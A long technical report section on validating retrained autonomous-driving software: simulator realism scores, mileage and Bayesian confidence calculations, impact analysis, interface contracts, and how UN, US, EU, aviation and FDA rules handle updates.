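One approach compares simulated traffic with recorded traffic statistically. *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (2023), a public competition, defines realistic traffic as traffic that matches the full range of human behaviour. For each recorded scene, the simulator generates 32 possible futures, which are used to estimate how likely the real future was. For example, if 8 of the 32 put a car in the same speed range as in the recording, the estimated likelihood for that speed is about 0.25. The total score combines nine such measures, covering motion, interactions with other road users,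 and position on the map. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) explains that collisions count for more than most of the other measures because they are critical to safety.

A high realism score does not guarantee that the traffic behaves sensibly. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), the model with the highest realism score, 0.755, had a worse collision rate and completed fewer of its tasks than models that scored about 0.725. The competition also scores only some of the road users in each scene. *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (2026) therefore adds checks for abnormal events among all moving road users. These checks still exclude vehicles that stand still throughout the scene, such as a stationary school bus.

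In *Simulator realism*, Urtasun (2025), the founder of Waabi, makes a more basic objection to statistical comparisons. A truck might brake hard equally often in simulation and on the road, but for different reasons. In simulation it might be reacting to pedestrians who are not there, and on the road to scraps of tyre. The statistics would match even though the simulator was useless for finding the fault.

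Waabi instead uses paired tests. It records a real drive, rebuilds the scene in the simulator with the same traffic, weather and road, and lets the same software release drive there for some tens of seconds. It then compares the two paths:

realism score = (1 − average relative distance between the paths) × 100

Waabi reports a score of 99.7 per cent for its simulator. This is more relevant evidence than matching statistics, because it compares what the software did in the same situation in simulation and on the road. But the score is an average, which can hide serious mismatches. If 997 of 1,000 paired drives matched perfectly and the other three had a relative distance of 1, the score would also be 99.7. Waabi's five published examples score between 99.0 and 99.8, and all involve lane changes or merging traffic. A developer who relies on simulation to approve updates would also want to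 know how often the simulator passes a version that fails the same test on the road.

Paired tests are also limited because they need a real drive for comparison. Developers can collect plenty of lane changes, but they cannot safely stage near collisions with children, the cases where they most need a simulator.

Waymo has gone further in simulating rare events. Its World Model, which builds on Google DeepMind's Genie 3, generates camera images and lidar data for scenes such as a tornado or an elephant on the road. It can also show what might have happened if a car had left its recorded route. Waymo says the results remain realistic in cases where simulators that only reconstruct recorded scenes do not, but it has not published a score comparable to Waabi's. According to Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026), Waymo's internal benchmarks show "the highest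 level of realism to date".

Axios quotes two safety researchers who doubt this use of simulation. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to NHTSA, objects to using simulated data both to build such models and to validate them. Philip Koopman asks, "You have AI talking to AI. Where's the ground truth?" Waymo responded by citing its record of ten times fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers over 127 million miles. That record reflects the combined effect of simulation, road testing and every other check, so it cannot show how much to trust any one simulator result.

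### Re-validating the simulator after an update

A realism score describes a particular combination of driving software, simulator and conditions. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) points out that retraining the driving software can change which differences between simulation and reality matter. Suppose simulated school buses always switch off their lights as they start to move, but real ones sometimes do so a second earlier. This would not affect a version of the software that ignores the lights when predicting the bus's movements. A retrained version that relies on them could drive well in the simulator and badly on the road, even though the simulator is unchanged.

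An update also takes the car into situations where nobody has compared the simulator with reality. If the old version always waited behind school buses, its paired tests contain no drives past one, so they provide no evidence of whether simulated children and drivers would react to a passing car as real ones would.

Simulators change too, often because developers retrain them on new recordings from the fleet. Changes that make a simulator more realistic in some conditions can make it less realistic in others. Suppose the old driving software failed in 40 of 10,000 scenarios in last year's simulator, and the new software fails in 30 in this year's. If the old software fails in only 25 scenarios in this year's simulator, the update has made the driving worse, and the drop from 40 to 30 came from easier simulated traffic. Developers can avoid mistaking such a drop for progress by running both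 versions in the same simulator, which means keeping the old software in working order.

Waymo's driving model and simulator share a foundation model, so they could make the same mistake about buses. If simulated buses drove off whenever the car's software predicted they would, hurrying out of their way would appear to be the right decision.

Repeating every paired test after every update would be expensive. The same review recommends an impact analysis to select which tests to repeat. It also calls for experiments that measure how much road testing the analysis saves and how many important disagreements between simulation and reality it misses. Until those results exist, developers have to use their own judgment to select the tests. A change to how cars predict the intentions of other road users affects almost every encounter in traffic, so it would justify repeating a wide range of tests,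 including those for uncommon encounters such as a stopped school bus.

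## Deciding how much earlier evidence still counts

Simulators and test tracks can show that an updated car avoids the faults its developers thought to look for, but not that it kills fewer than one person per 100 million miles, because no simulator reproduces every rare circumstance at its true frequency. Evidence for that claim has to come largely from real roads, and a new release starts with no road miles of its own.

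### How many miles one version needs

Suppose the chance of a fatal crash is p in every mile, whatever happened in the miles before. The chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is almost exactly e^(−pn) when p is small. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below p, developers need a run so long that a car with rate p would complete it only 5 per cent of the time:

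e^(−pn) = 0.05, so n = ln(20) ÷ p ≈ 3 ÷ p

To show with 95% confidence that a fleet has at most one fatal crash per 100 million miles, it must drive about 300 million miles without a fatal crash or a change of software. A fleet that drives 5 million miles a week needs 60 weeks to do this. One fatal crash in that time raises the requirement to about 474 million miles.

If the company releases new software every four weeks, each version drives 20 million miles. A clean record over that distance supports a claim of at most one event per 6.7 million miles, which is 15 times the target rate. Four weeks of driving is enough only for claims about more common events. For instance, showing that serious injuries occur at most once per 5 million miles takes 15 million miles without one, or three weeks of driving.

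Kalra and Paddock made this calculation well known in a 2016 study for the RAND Corporation, a US research institute. The death rate on US roads in 2013 was 1.09 per 100 million miles, and a car would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it matches that rate. Strigini (2021) restates this as 12.5 years of continuous driving for 100 cars at 25 miles per hour. Waymo's fleet has since driven more than 200 million miles, so the distance is no longer out of reach. The obstacle now is that developers replace each version long before it has driven that far.

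Published fleet figures, such as Waymo's safety record over 127 million miles, avoid the problem by pooling software versions. If such a record covered 20 versions with equal mileage, and one crashed three times as often as each of the others, the pooled crash rate would be only 10 per cent higher than if all 20 had the same low rate. A pooled record is therefore good evidence about how well a company develops and tests its software, but much weaker evidence about the version it released last week.

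*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) argues that road tests support a reliability claim only for the version tested. For learned components, it says data from earlier versions is probably unusable, because nobody can explain how the old and new networks differ. Under this strict rule, a fleet with monthly releases could never use its own driving data to support a claim about deaths.

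### How confidence shrinks with each update

A less strict approach keeps the old evidence and subtracts something for doubt about the update. Suppose developers are 95 per cent confident that the old version meets the target and 90 per cent confident that the new one is no worse. If both beliefs are true, the new version meets the target too. In the worst case the two doubts never overlap, so they add up:

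guaranteed confidence = 100 − 5 − 10 = 85 per cent

After five such updates, the guaranteed confidence is 100 − 5 − (5 × 10) = 45 per cent, and after ten it is zero. If the doubts were independent, confidence after five updates would be 56 per cent. If developers could be 99 per cent confident in each update, the guaranteed confidence after five would still be 90 per cent.

These figures are lower limits because a version slightly worse than its predecessor may still meet the target, and because each version's own driving adds evidence that the subtraction leaves out. But the calculation is valid only under demanding assumptions. "No worse" has to refer to the same event and operating conditions as the target, so confidence that an update causes no more hard braking does not support a claim about deaths.

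Both percentages must also be probabilities that the claim is true. The 95 per cent in the mileage calculation instead means that a car that missed the target would have had at most a 5 per cent chance of such a clean record. The probability that this particular car meets the target also depends on how likely that was before it drove.

Finally, the developer needs evidence for the 90 per cent figure, and might use its own release history. If none of 30 earlier updates turned out worse than its predecessor, the same calculation puts the share of harmful updates at up to 3 ÷ 30, or 10 per cent. However, the developer would not know whether any of those updates had raised the rate of deaths, because no version drove far enough to show it.

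### Conservative Bayesian inference

Bayesian methods start from a prior, a probability distribution over the possible failure rates, and update it with the driving record to give the probability that a claim is true. When the record contains few failures or none, the result depends heavily on the shape of the prior, and nobody can justify that shape in detail. In conservative Bayesian inference, an assessor makes only a few defensible statements about the prior. The result is the lowest confidence in the claim that any prior consistent with those statements would give.

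Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied the method to the RAND question. The assessor's main statement is that, with confidence θ, the car's death rate is no higher than an engineering goal ε, which is much stricter than the target p. The least favourable prior then puts the rest of the probability just above the target, because a car that barely misses the target is the hardest to tell from a good one. After n miles without a death,

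odds that the car meets the target = θ ÷ (1 − θ) × e^(n(p − ε))

Suppose the goal is to be 100 times safer than human drivers, and the assessor is 90 per cent confident before road testing that the car achieves it. Reaching 95 per cent confidence then takes 69 million miles instead of RAND's 275 million. An assessor who starts with only 10 per cent confidence needs 476 million. The saving comes from the evidence behind the initial belief, such as proofs about a simple backup system that can stop the car. No amount of clean driving can support a rate below the goal, because the assessor has stated no belief about lower rates.

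After one death, the method requires 3.88 billion miles to support a rate of 4.12 deaths per billion miles, even with 90 per cent initial confidence. A standard prior that treats all failure rates as equally likely requires 1.15 billion. The difference arises because the assessor also states the lowest rate that is physically possible, given problems such as tyre failures. Zhao and colleagues set this at one death per quadrillion miles. In the worst case, a good car has a rate that low, so a single death is strong evidence that this car is not a good one.

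For an update, the assessor also states how confident they are that the new version is no worse than the old. In the table, the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, and the developers want 95 per cent confidence that the new one is at least as safe as human drivers. The rows come from Zhao and colleagues, except the 90 per cent row, which applies their formula to the earlier example.

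| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Miles without a death that the new version needs | Time at 5 million miles a week |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | None | None |
| 99% | 19 million | 4 weeks |
| 90% | 117 million | 23 weeks |
| 80% | About 170 million | 34 weeks |

In the 90 per cent case, the formula gives a confidence of 84 per cent before the new version has driven at all. This is slightly below the 85 per cent from simple subtraction because the assessor stated the 90 per cent before the old version built up its clean record, and that record makes the old version harder to match.

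In the last two rows, the new version needs more miles than the old one did. The assessment of the old version started from a strong belief that it had reached its engineering goal, whereas confidence in the new version rests only on the comparison. Developers who have equally strong separate grounds for believing in the new version should state them.

More clean driving by the old version can even lower confidence in the new one. The worst case includes the possibility that the old version is nearly perfect and the new one just misses the target, and every clean mile by the old version makes this more plausible. Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, remove this effect with a stronger assumption, unconditional improvement: however safe the old version is, the new one is no worse with probability φ. As the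 old version's clean record grows without limit, the worst-case odds on the new version approach

φ ÷ (1 − φ) × e^(m(p − ε))

where m is the distance that the new version has driven without a death. At m = 0, the confidence is simply φ. Even an unlimited record for the old version therefore cannot guarantee more than the developers' confidence in the update. If φ is 90 per cent, the new version has to drive another 69 million miles to reach 95 per cent.

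The clearest case for unconditional improvement is an added safety monitor that can only prevent failures, because the new system then fails only where the old one did. Retraining usually introduces some regressions, so developers would instead have to argue from how often similar, carefully checked updates had made a system worse.

Old evidence loses much of its value even when the software stays the same. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues calculated how much a failure-free record from autumn and winter supports a claim about spring and summer, with a target of one failure per 1,000 scenarios. They assumed 90 per cent confidence that the second period was no worse than the first. A thousand failure-free scenarios from the first period replaced only about 120 from the second, and each additional one counted for less. They leave software updates to future work.

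### What these methods require

Each stated belief needs its own evidence, and which prior is the worst case depends on the question. Zhao and colleagues warn that the prior giving the lowest confidence in a limit is not the one giving the highest expected death rate, and that using the first prior for both leads to optimistic errors. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) derive a separate worst case for the chance that software will run without failure over a future period.

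The calculations also assume that the outcome of each mile is independent of the others, although a car that copes with a junction once will probably cope with it again. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends the conservative approach to cases where assessors doubt this assumption.

Old logs may also lack the necessary detail. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that either allows a planned action or intervenes. In their example, its 50,000 decisions include two needless interventions and two missed hazards. A log that recorded only "four failures" would not show how many were dangerous. They show that claims based on such coarse data can be dangerously optimistic even when assessors try to use it conservatively. A developer that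 wants to reuse its records therefore has to log the type of each failure, the software version and the driving conditions from the start.

The new version still has to drive its own miles before anyone can be fully confident in it. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, propose starting on a small scale and using safe operation at each stage to justify the next expansion. Even with these approaches, very low death rates are not easy to demonstrate. In a mailing-list post from December 2025, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, one of Zhao's co-authors concedes that "strong claims remain hard to prove".

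### Impact analysis, step by step

Road mileage is only one item in a safety case. To decide what happens to the other items, developers carry out an impact analysis. If they have retrained a perception network to recognise closed construction zones, they might proceed as follows:

1. They describe the whole change. Besides the new weights, it may include new label definitions, confidence thresholds and processing times.
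2. They find the claims about the network in the safety case and follow the argument upwards to every claim that relies on them.
3. They list the assumptions behind those claims. A braking rule may assume, for example, that the network is well calibrated.
4. They collect the evidence for each claim and assumption, and note which version produced it and under what conditions.
5. They keep an item if the network could not have affected the result, repeat it if the result might now differ, and replace it if the test is no longer suitable.
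6. They record their reasons, add any new hazards, and check whether the evidence still supports the top claim.

The table shows some possible decisions.

| Evidence | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Braking distance on a test track, with the brakes triggered by hand | Keep | The network plays no part in the test |
| Formal proof that the rule engine obeys the higher-priority rule | Keep | The proof covers any predicates the engine receives |
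| Detection of pedestrians at night | Repeat | The new weights may have introduced errors |
| Simulated drives in reactive traffic | Repeat | Different detections lead the car into different situations |
| Test images of construction zones | Replace | Developers used these images for the retraining |
| Miles driven without a death | Keep in part, and add new miles | Their value depends on confidence that the new version is no worse |

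Deciding to keep earlier evidence carries the most risk, because nobody then collects the data that could show the decision was wrong. Developers can check their reasoning by repeating a few randomly chosen tests whose results they kept. If a result changes, their map of what depends on the network is incomplete.

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends re-evaluating the whole system when a change affects the machine's body, physical authority, exposure to hazards or core behaviour. Whether retraining a pedestrian detector changes core behaviour is a matter of judgement, and that judgement determines most of the cost of re-evaluation.

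*CUBICS* (2026) proposes estimating the chance of failure separately for each kind of situation. Developers could then update their confidence about construction zones, for example, without recalculating everything else. This works well for new evidence about an unchanged network, but retraining can change how the network behaves in any situation, so developers would still have to check the other situations.

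### York's transfer assurance

Researchers at the University of York developed AMLAS, a six-stage method for building the safety case of a learned component. The stages cover the scope of the safety case, the requirements, the data, the training, the verification and the deployment. Repeating all of them after every retraining is slow and expensive. In *Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* (2023), Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues therefore proposed a way to repeat only part of the method.

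Before the first release, engineers search the safety case for assumptions that could become false and build a monitor for each. For example, the case might accept a classifier with 87 per cent accuracy because the car meets the object it detects only once in ten hours. A monitor would then count how often the classifier reports that object and raise an alert if the frequency changes.

After an alert, or when developers want to improve the network, people assess the effect on the safety case and write a change impact report. They may decide to restrict where the car drives, which requires no new network. If they retrain, they plan the training and the assurance together. For instance, they may freeze some layers of the network, hoping to keep the evidence about those layers and the old data, and to repeat only the AMLAS activities that concern the new data and the retrained layers. They then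 update the safety case and its monitors.

It is sensible to plan retraining with assurance in mind, but freezing weights does not guarantee unchanged behaviour, as the frozen lidar detector showed. Partial retraining invalidates earlier evidence about the network's output, though evidence that the old training data was correctly labelled can still count. The hardest part of the problem is partial assurance of networks that learn in increments, and Picardi and colleagues acknowledge that they do not yet have a strategy for it.

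### A safety case written for updates

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* provides a template, the continuous-evolution pattern, for a safety case that developers revise with every release. The top claim is that the system "remains acceptably safe after update U". Four kinds of support stand beneath it:

- Developers followed a formal change-control procedure, with a way to return to the earlier version.
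- Safety tests show no statistically significant decline from the earlier version.
- Safety performance indicators, such as the rate of hard braking, stay within limits that the developers set in advance.
- An audit trail shows who checked and approved the revised case.

The second item is too weak as it stands, because a small test can miss a real decline. Suppose the old version fails in 10 of 10,000 simulated scenarios and the new one in 15 of another 10,000. The difference is not statistically significant, but the new version's true failure rate could still be more than twice the old one's. Developers who ran fewer tests would be even more likely to pass.

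The same document has a better criterion in its pattern for systems without a known right answer. Developers set the largest acceptable decline beforehand and must show, with a stated confidence, that the real decline is smaller, so too little testing leads to rejection. The document's case study, of software that assesses bids for government contracts, uses this pattern and therefore does not test the continuous-evolution pattern.

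A safety case can also contain claims about future releases. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* describes an argument about the product's safety that covers future releases as well as the past. Pooled fleet records are most useful for the claims about future releases.

### Interface contracts and local re-assurance

Zheng and colleagues suggest using interface contracts to limit the work after an update. A contract lists the conditions under which a component should work, such as sensor quality and weather, and the properties its output should then have, such as a maximum delay or well-calibrated confidence. They argue that if an updated network still satisfies its contract, developers may need to renew only the evidence about that network. If the meaning of its output changes, several later claims may fail.

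In the earlier example, a network underestimated distances by a fifth, and engineers lowered the braking threshold to 16 metres to compensate. If the contract had allowed errors of up to 20 per cent in either direction, both the faulty network and the corrected one would have satisfied it. Yet the correction made the car dangerous, because the threshold was still set for the old error.

The contract would have worked if engineers had checked the braking rule against every error the contract allowed. The car needed 18 metres to stop. A network that overestimates by a fifth reports 18 metres as 21.6, so the rule would have to brake at a reported distance of 21.6 metres. With a network that underestimates by a fifth, the same rule would brake 27 metres from the pedestrian, 9 metres earlier than necessary, so covering every permitted error may cause more needless stops. Local re-assurance is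 sound only if the evidence about the rest of the system covers everything the contract permits, and tests with the old network cover only one of the permitted behaviours.

A contract can also omit something that no single component controls. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (*Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, 2022) studied a simulated car driven by a neural network, with a separate lidar-based monitor that could brake in an emergency. They saved the network at several stages of training and let each version drive the same routes until it crashed. They then replayed those drives and let the monitor brake in the last two seconds before the crash. Further training could make the monitor less effective, and could even reduce the safety of the car as a whole while improving the network's own driving.

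Retraining can improve a network and still lead to more crashes. Suppose the network causes 100 dangerous situations per million kilometres and the monitor resolves 90 of them, which leaves 10 crashes. After retraining, the network causes only 40, but it has mostly learned to avoid the situations that the monitor handled well. The monitor resolves 24 of the 40, which leaves 16 crashes. A contract for each component could still hold, because the network has improved and the monitor has not changed. Those contracts would leave out the share of the network's remaining mistakes that the monitor can catch. Terrosi and colleagues used a primitive car at an early stage of training, so their result shows that the effect is possible but not how common it is.

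Before relying on a contract, developers can look for such gaps in simulation by replacing the network with artificial versions that satisfy the contract but make different errors. One version might always overestimate distance, while another might make only a few errors, all involving people beside parked vans. If the car crashes with any of these versions, either the contract needs another condition or the rest of the system needs to tolerate more error.

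### Reassessing a part or the whole

Zheng et al. and Picardi et al. favour modular re-assurance, in which developers renew only the affected parts of the assurance case. Their strongest argument is that complete assessments are expensive, so developers would delay repairs to known faults if every update required one. Zheng et al. accept that evidence about components does not automatically show that the whole system is safe, and they say the rules for combining that evidence still need research.

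Terrosi and colleagues argue, by contrast, that any change to a learned controller invalidates the estimate of how well its monitor works, so the developer has to test the whole vehicle again. The school-bus fault supports their argument, since an unchanged feature failed when it received new predictions. But developers cannot drive 300 million new miles for every release, so even supporters of complete reassessment need a way to reuse some road evidence from earlier releases.

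The choice can differ for each kind of evidence. Closed-loop simulation is practical to repeat for the whole vehicle after every learned change, and it can reveal interactions that developers had not mapped. Track tests of the brakes and proofs about the rule engine usually still count. Developers should explicitly discount road records based on a stated confidence in the update, and recalculate the discount from the last version with strong evidence of its own, so that the accumulated doubt remains visible.

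Developers can also measure how many regressions modular re-assurance would miss. For each of their last 20 updates, they can use impact analysis to select tests, then run the full test suite. Any regression that only the unselected tests reveal points to a dependency that the analysis overlooked.

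## Getting a change approved

Developers may need an outside authority's approval before they release an update, even when they are satisfied with the evidence for it. An authority can approve each changed version, approve a plan of limited changes in advance, or let the manufacturer decide and require repairs if a safety defect appears later.

| | Approval of the changed version | Approval of a plan of changes | Self-certification and recall |
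|---|---|---|---|
| Before a release | The developer applies to the authority if the change affects what it approved | The developer tests the change in the way the approved plan requires | The developer decides alone whether the change is safe enough |
| After a release | The developer monitors the system and reports problems | The developer monitors the system, and applies again for any change outside the plan | The developer must report and repair safety defects |
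| Example | Road vehicles in the EU | Medical devices in the US | Road vehicles in the US |

### The new UN rules for automated driving

In June 2026, WP.29, the UN's forum for vehicle rules, voted for two related texts on automated driving. UN Regulation No. 185 belongs to a 1958 agreement under which countries recognise one another's type approvals. A type approval is an authority's confirmation, before sale, that a vehicle design meets the rules. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 belongs to a 1998 agreement that also includes the US, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

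Regulation No. 185 was still a draft after the vote, and the United Nations (2026) sent it to the member countries on 30 July. It will be considered adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, by about 30 January 2027, and it would enter into force on the day of its adoption. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* had reported in June that the rules would take effect in roughly a month, but the United Nations treaty notice is the authoritative source.

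According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), a vote by WP.29 formally establishes the global regulation. Each country is then expected to start incorporating all or part of it into national law. A country that decides it cannot must explain why in writing. American manufacturers therefore have no new duties until the US acts.

Both texts require a safety management system, a safety case, and monitoring after release. Developers must also test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, reports in *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) that the co-chair of the drafting group told WP.29 that the texts rely more on these duties than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. An authority assessing an update therefore has to judge whether the revised safety case is still convincing, not just repeat a fixed set of tests.

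Assessors need to compare an update with the previous version as well as with human drivers. UN News reports that automated driving must match or exceed a competent human driver. Similarly, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs type approval of fully automated vehicles, defines unreasonable risk as a higher overall risk than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable situations. But if a fleet crashed a tenth as often as human drivers and an update doubled its crash rate, the new version would still crash only a fifth as often as human drivers, so a human benchmark alone would not stop the regression.

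China has chosen a mandatory national standard, GB 44721:2026. It applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later.

### How a software update gets type approval

UN Regulation No. 156, in force since 2021, deals with software updates for vehicles in general. For a retrained network, the procedure is roughly as follows:

1. Before granting type approval, an authority audits the manufacturer's software update management system, which is its set of procedures for controlling updates.
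2. For each update, the manufacturer identifies the vehicles and software versions concerned.
3. It assesses whether the update affects anything that a type approval covers, and records the result.
4. If so, it applies to the authority to extend the approval or grant a new one.
5. The approved software gets a new identification number, and the manufacturer releases it.

Manufacturers have most of the discretion because they assess their own updates. *UNECE R156*, a guide by the software supplier itemis, explains that a manufacturer must be able to prove whether an update affects the approval. The authority audits the procedure for deciding this, but it may not see an update that the manufacturer has judged irrelevant. A company in a hurry has a reason to judge leniently.

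A retrained pedestrian detector affects how an approved vehicle drives. Even a revised confidence threshold counts as a software update, because the regulation's definition, in the copy on Glama, includes "a change of the configuration parameters". The manufacturer therefore has to assess edits to the rule base as well as new network weights.

According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of a UN working document, "learning does not occur as incremental training in the field" in regulated vehicle safety systems. This would rule out a car that changes the weights of such a system while driving. Retraining produces a new version, which needs re-validation, re-verification, re-assessment and a controlled release under Regulation No. 156.

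The working document appears to be part of a reference document that an informal UN group on AI is preparing. It has no legal force, and the sentence about learning describes practice without prohibiting anything. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists the formal version for submission to WP.29 in June 2027. The drafters' guidance is to keep the language conceptual and avoid prescriptive advice, according to a GlobalAutoRegs summary.

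GlobalAutoRegs' *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* (2024) is an earlier document with a firmer status, since WP.29 adopted it in June 2024. It recommends that software updates from AI functions not significantly modify certified functions unless certification resumes. But it is also guidance, and its drafters had replaced "resolution" in the title with "guidance document" because the text was not yet mature. The binding duty to seek approval comes from Regulation No. 156 and the regulations that cover particular vehicle systems.

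At a UN meeting in September 2022, the expert from OICA, the international carmakers' association, agreed that a new version of AI software relevant to type approval needs approval before deployment. The expert from the International Telecommunication Union said that developers would need to freeze and test such software first (GlobalAutoRegs' *Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2022)).

### Self-certification and recall in the United States

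The US has no type approval for road vehicles. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, which cover equipment such as brakes and lights but not an automated vehicle's driving as a whole. A company can therefore retrain its network and release the result without asking NHTSA for approval. States can add their own requirements. California, for example, requires permits for testing and deployment.

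Federal law applies mainly when something goes wrong. A manufacturer that determines its vehicles have a safety defect must report it to NHTSA within five working days, notify owners and repair the vehicles free of charge. NHTSA can also investigate and order a recall. For automated vehicles, the repair is often another software update, which does not require a workshop visit.

This system allows fast repairs. Waymo finished installing its school-bus hotfix 23 days before it filed the recall. But the system had also allowed Waymo to release the faulty version without outside approval. Recalls also cover only defects that somebody has recognised, so if an update makes a car slightly worse at detecting cyclists and nobody notices the pattern, the company has no known defect to report.

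NHTSA is revising its voluntary guidance on automated driving. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), the revision may cover safety cases, monitoring and improvements after deployment, and the comment period runs until 31 July 2027. Because the guidance is voluntary, it would not require approval for updates.

### Machines that change their own behaviour under EU law

The EU Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) applies from 20 January 2027 and covers factory robots such as the screw-fastening robot. It excludes road vehicles under EU type approval, except for machinery mounted on them. It also excludes aircraft where aviation law already covers the same risks.

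The regulation does not ban learning in service. It sets special conditions for machinery with "self-evolving behaviour", a term it does not define:

- If a self-evolving system based on machine learning performs a safety function, an independent body has to assess it before sale.
- The manufacturer's risk assessment must cover hazards that could arise as the behaviour evolves in the intended way.
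- The machine must not act beyond its defined task and movement space.
- Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning.
- It must be possible to correct the machine at any time.

The ban on hazardous changes resembles the protected invariants that engineers can place around a rule base. A robot could learn to align screws better, for example, but not to raise its speed limit near people. The torque limit is a less obvious case because machinery law mainly protects people around the machine, whereas a loose screw may endanger somebody who later drives the car.

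It is also unclear whether a network that the manufacturer trained in advance and froze counts as self-evolving. If it does, many more safety components need independent assessment. Even if it does not, the manufacturer has to consider what happens each time it releases a retrained version.

Whoever makes a "substantial modification" can become legally responsible as the manufacturer and need a new conformity assessment. The definition covers only changes that the original manufacturer did not foresee or plan, and that create a new hazard or increase an existing risk. The change must also require either new protective devices that affect the safety control system or extra measures for stability or strength. A retrained network that misses more people could therefore increase the risk without meeting the definition, if nobody concludes that the robot needs such devices or measures. The manufacturer's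 other duties would still apply.

The EU AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, has a broader test. A change to a high-risk AI system is a substantial modification if the provider did not plan it in the original conformity assessment and it either affects compliance with the Act's main requirements or changes the system's intended purpose. The system then needs a new conformity assessment.

The Act makes an explicit exception for systems that continue to learn. Changes to the system and its performance do not count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them at the time of the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. Writing that the system "will improve with experience" does not qualify, because it does not specify the changes.

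The Act also requires providers to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which a learning system's biased outputs influence its future inputs. A car that learns from its own labels runs this risk, but the rules do not apply to it directly because the Act leaves road vehicles and civil aircraft largely to their own safety laws. It also excludes systems used only for military purposes.

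The strength of an exception for planned changes depends on how well the plan is assessed. The Act lets providers of many high-risk systems assess themselves, so a system can start to change before anyone outside the provider has read the plan. Products that already require independent assessment get a stronger check.

As published in 2024, the Act set its requirements to apply from August 2026 for uses on its high-risk list and from August 2027 for high-risk products. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, so manufacturers should check the consolidated text. The transition rules can also discourage updates, because most high-risk systems already on the market before the requirements apply have to comply only if their design later changes significantly.

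### Aviation accepts trained systems before learning ones

Aviation authorities approve a design, and significant changes to it need further approval. In its 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) distinguished "learned" AI, which has finished training before it enters service, from "learning" AI, which continues to change in operation. The FAA plans to gain experience with learned systems first.

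The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) set a similar limit in its 2024 guidance on machine learning. It covers systems that developers train offline and freeze before approval, and it excludes learning during operation. In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation on more formal specifications for trustworthy AI.

Under this approach, an airline or drone maker can still use flight data to improve a network offline, with whatever approval each change requires. Neither authority has permanently ruled out learning in service, but a developer who wants it today would have to help develop a way to approve it as well as build the system.

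### Approving a plan of changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has the most developed scheme for approving changes before they happen. A significant change to a medical device normally needs a new application. In December 2022, Congress allowed manufacturers to skip the new application for changes described in a predetermined change control plan, which the FDA reviews along with the device. The FDA's guidance for devices that use AI divides the plan into three parts, which the table applies to a medical device and a robot. The medical example expands on a case in the FDA's 2019 discussion paper, and the robot's plan is hypothetical.

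| Part of the plan | Alarm for patients in intensive care | Torque limit of the screw robot |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Retrain the software to give fewer false alarms without missing more emergencies | Set the limit for M3 screws in one alloy anywhere from 0.54 to 0.60 Nm, in steps of 0.01 |
| Modification protocol | Rules for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing the new version, with pass marks set in advance | At least 500 recorded fastenings, a test of clamping force, and a named engineer who can reject the change |
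| Impact assessment | Benefits and risks, such as missed emergencies in groups of patients with little data | Benefits and risks, such as screws that work loose |

In the FDA's example, the software monitors signals such as heart activity and blood pressure and sounds an alarm if a patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer later retrains it and shows that it gives fewer false alarms while detecting at least as many emergencies. The plan covers this change, so the manufacturer can release it without another review. In a second scenario, the manufacturer finds that the software can predict instability 15 minutes ahead and wants to advertise this. The plan does not cover this new claim, so the FDA has to review it.

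A vehicle developer could write a similar plan for reducing needless stops without missing more pedestrians. Testing would be the harder part. A manufacturer can test a hospital alarm on stored patient recordings, but the protocol for a car would need closed-loop simulation, a check of the simulator and probably some track tests.

The robot's plan shows why this scheme works well for a bounded recalibration. The plan permits only seven torque limits, and engineers can test them all before the authority approves it, so the approval in effect covers every result the plan allows. At the lowest limit, the screw clamps about 10 per cent less firmly than at 0.60 Nm, if friction stays the same. If that is still firm enough, choosing among the seven later adds little risk from weak clamping.

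A reviewer cannot check every version of a network that retraining might produce. Even if retraining could change just 100 weights, each with only two possible values, there would be about 10³⁰ versions. The plan can specify the data, the training method and the pass marks, but not the resulting network, so the authority has to trust that the tests would reveal a bad one. That can be reasonable for a narrow change, such as adapting a detector to a new camera, if the tests cover the ways the change could go wrong.

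Open-ended learning fits the scheme worst, because a developer who cannot say what the system will learn cannot describe the modifications, choose suitable tests or assess the impact. The FDA's guidance allows automatic changes, including those that adapt a device to one site, but the plan must specify them and explain how the manufacturer will verify them.

A plan should also set fixed limits relative to the approved baseline, as the robot's range of torque limits does. Otherwise, permitted updates could add up to the gradual decline that Feng and colleagues simulated.

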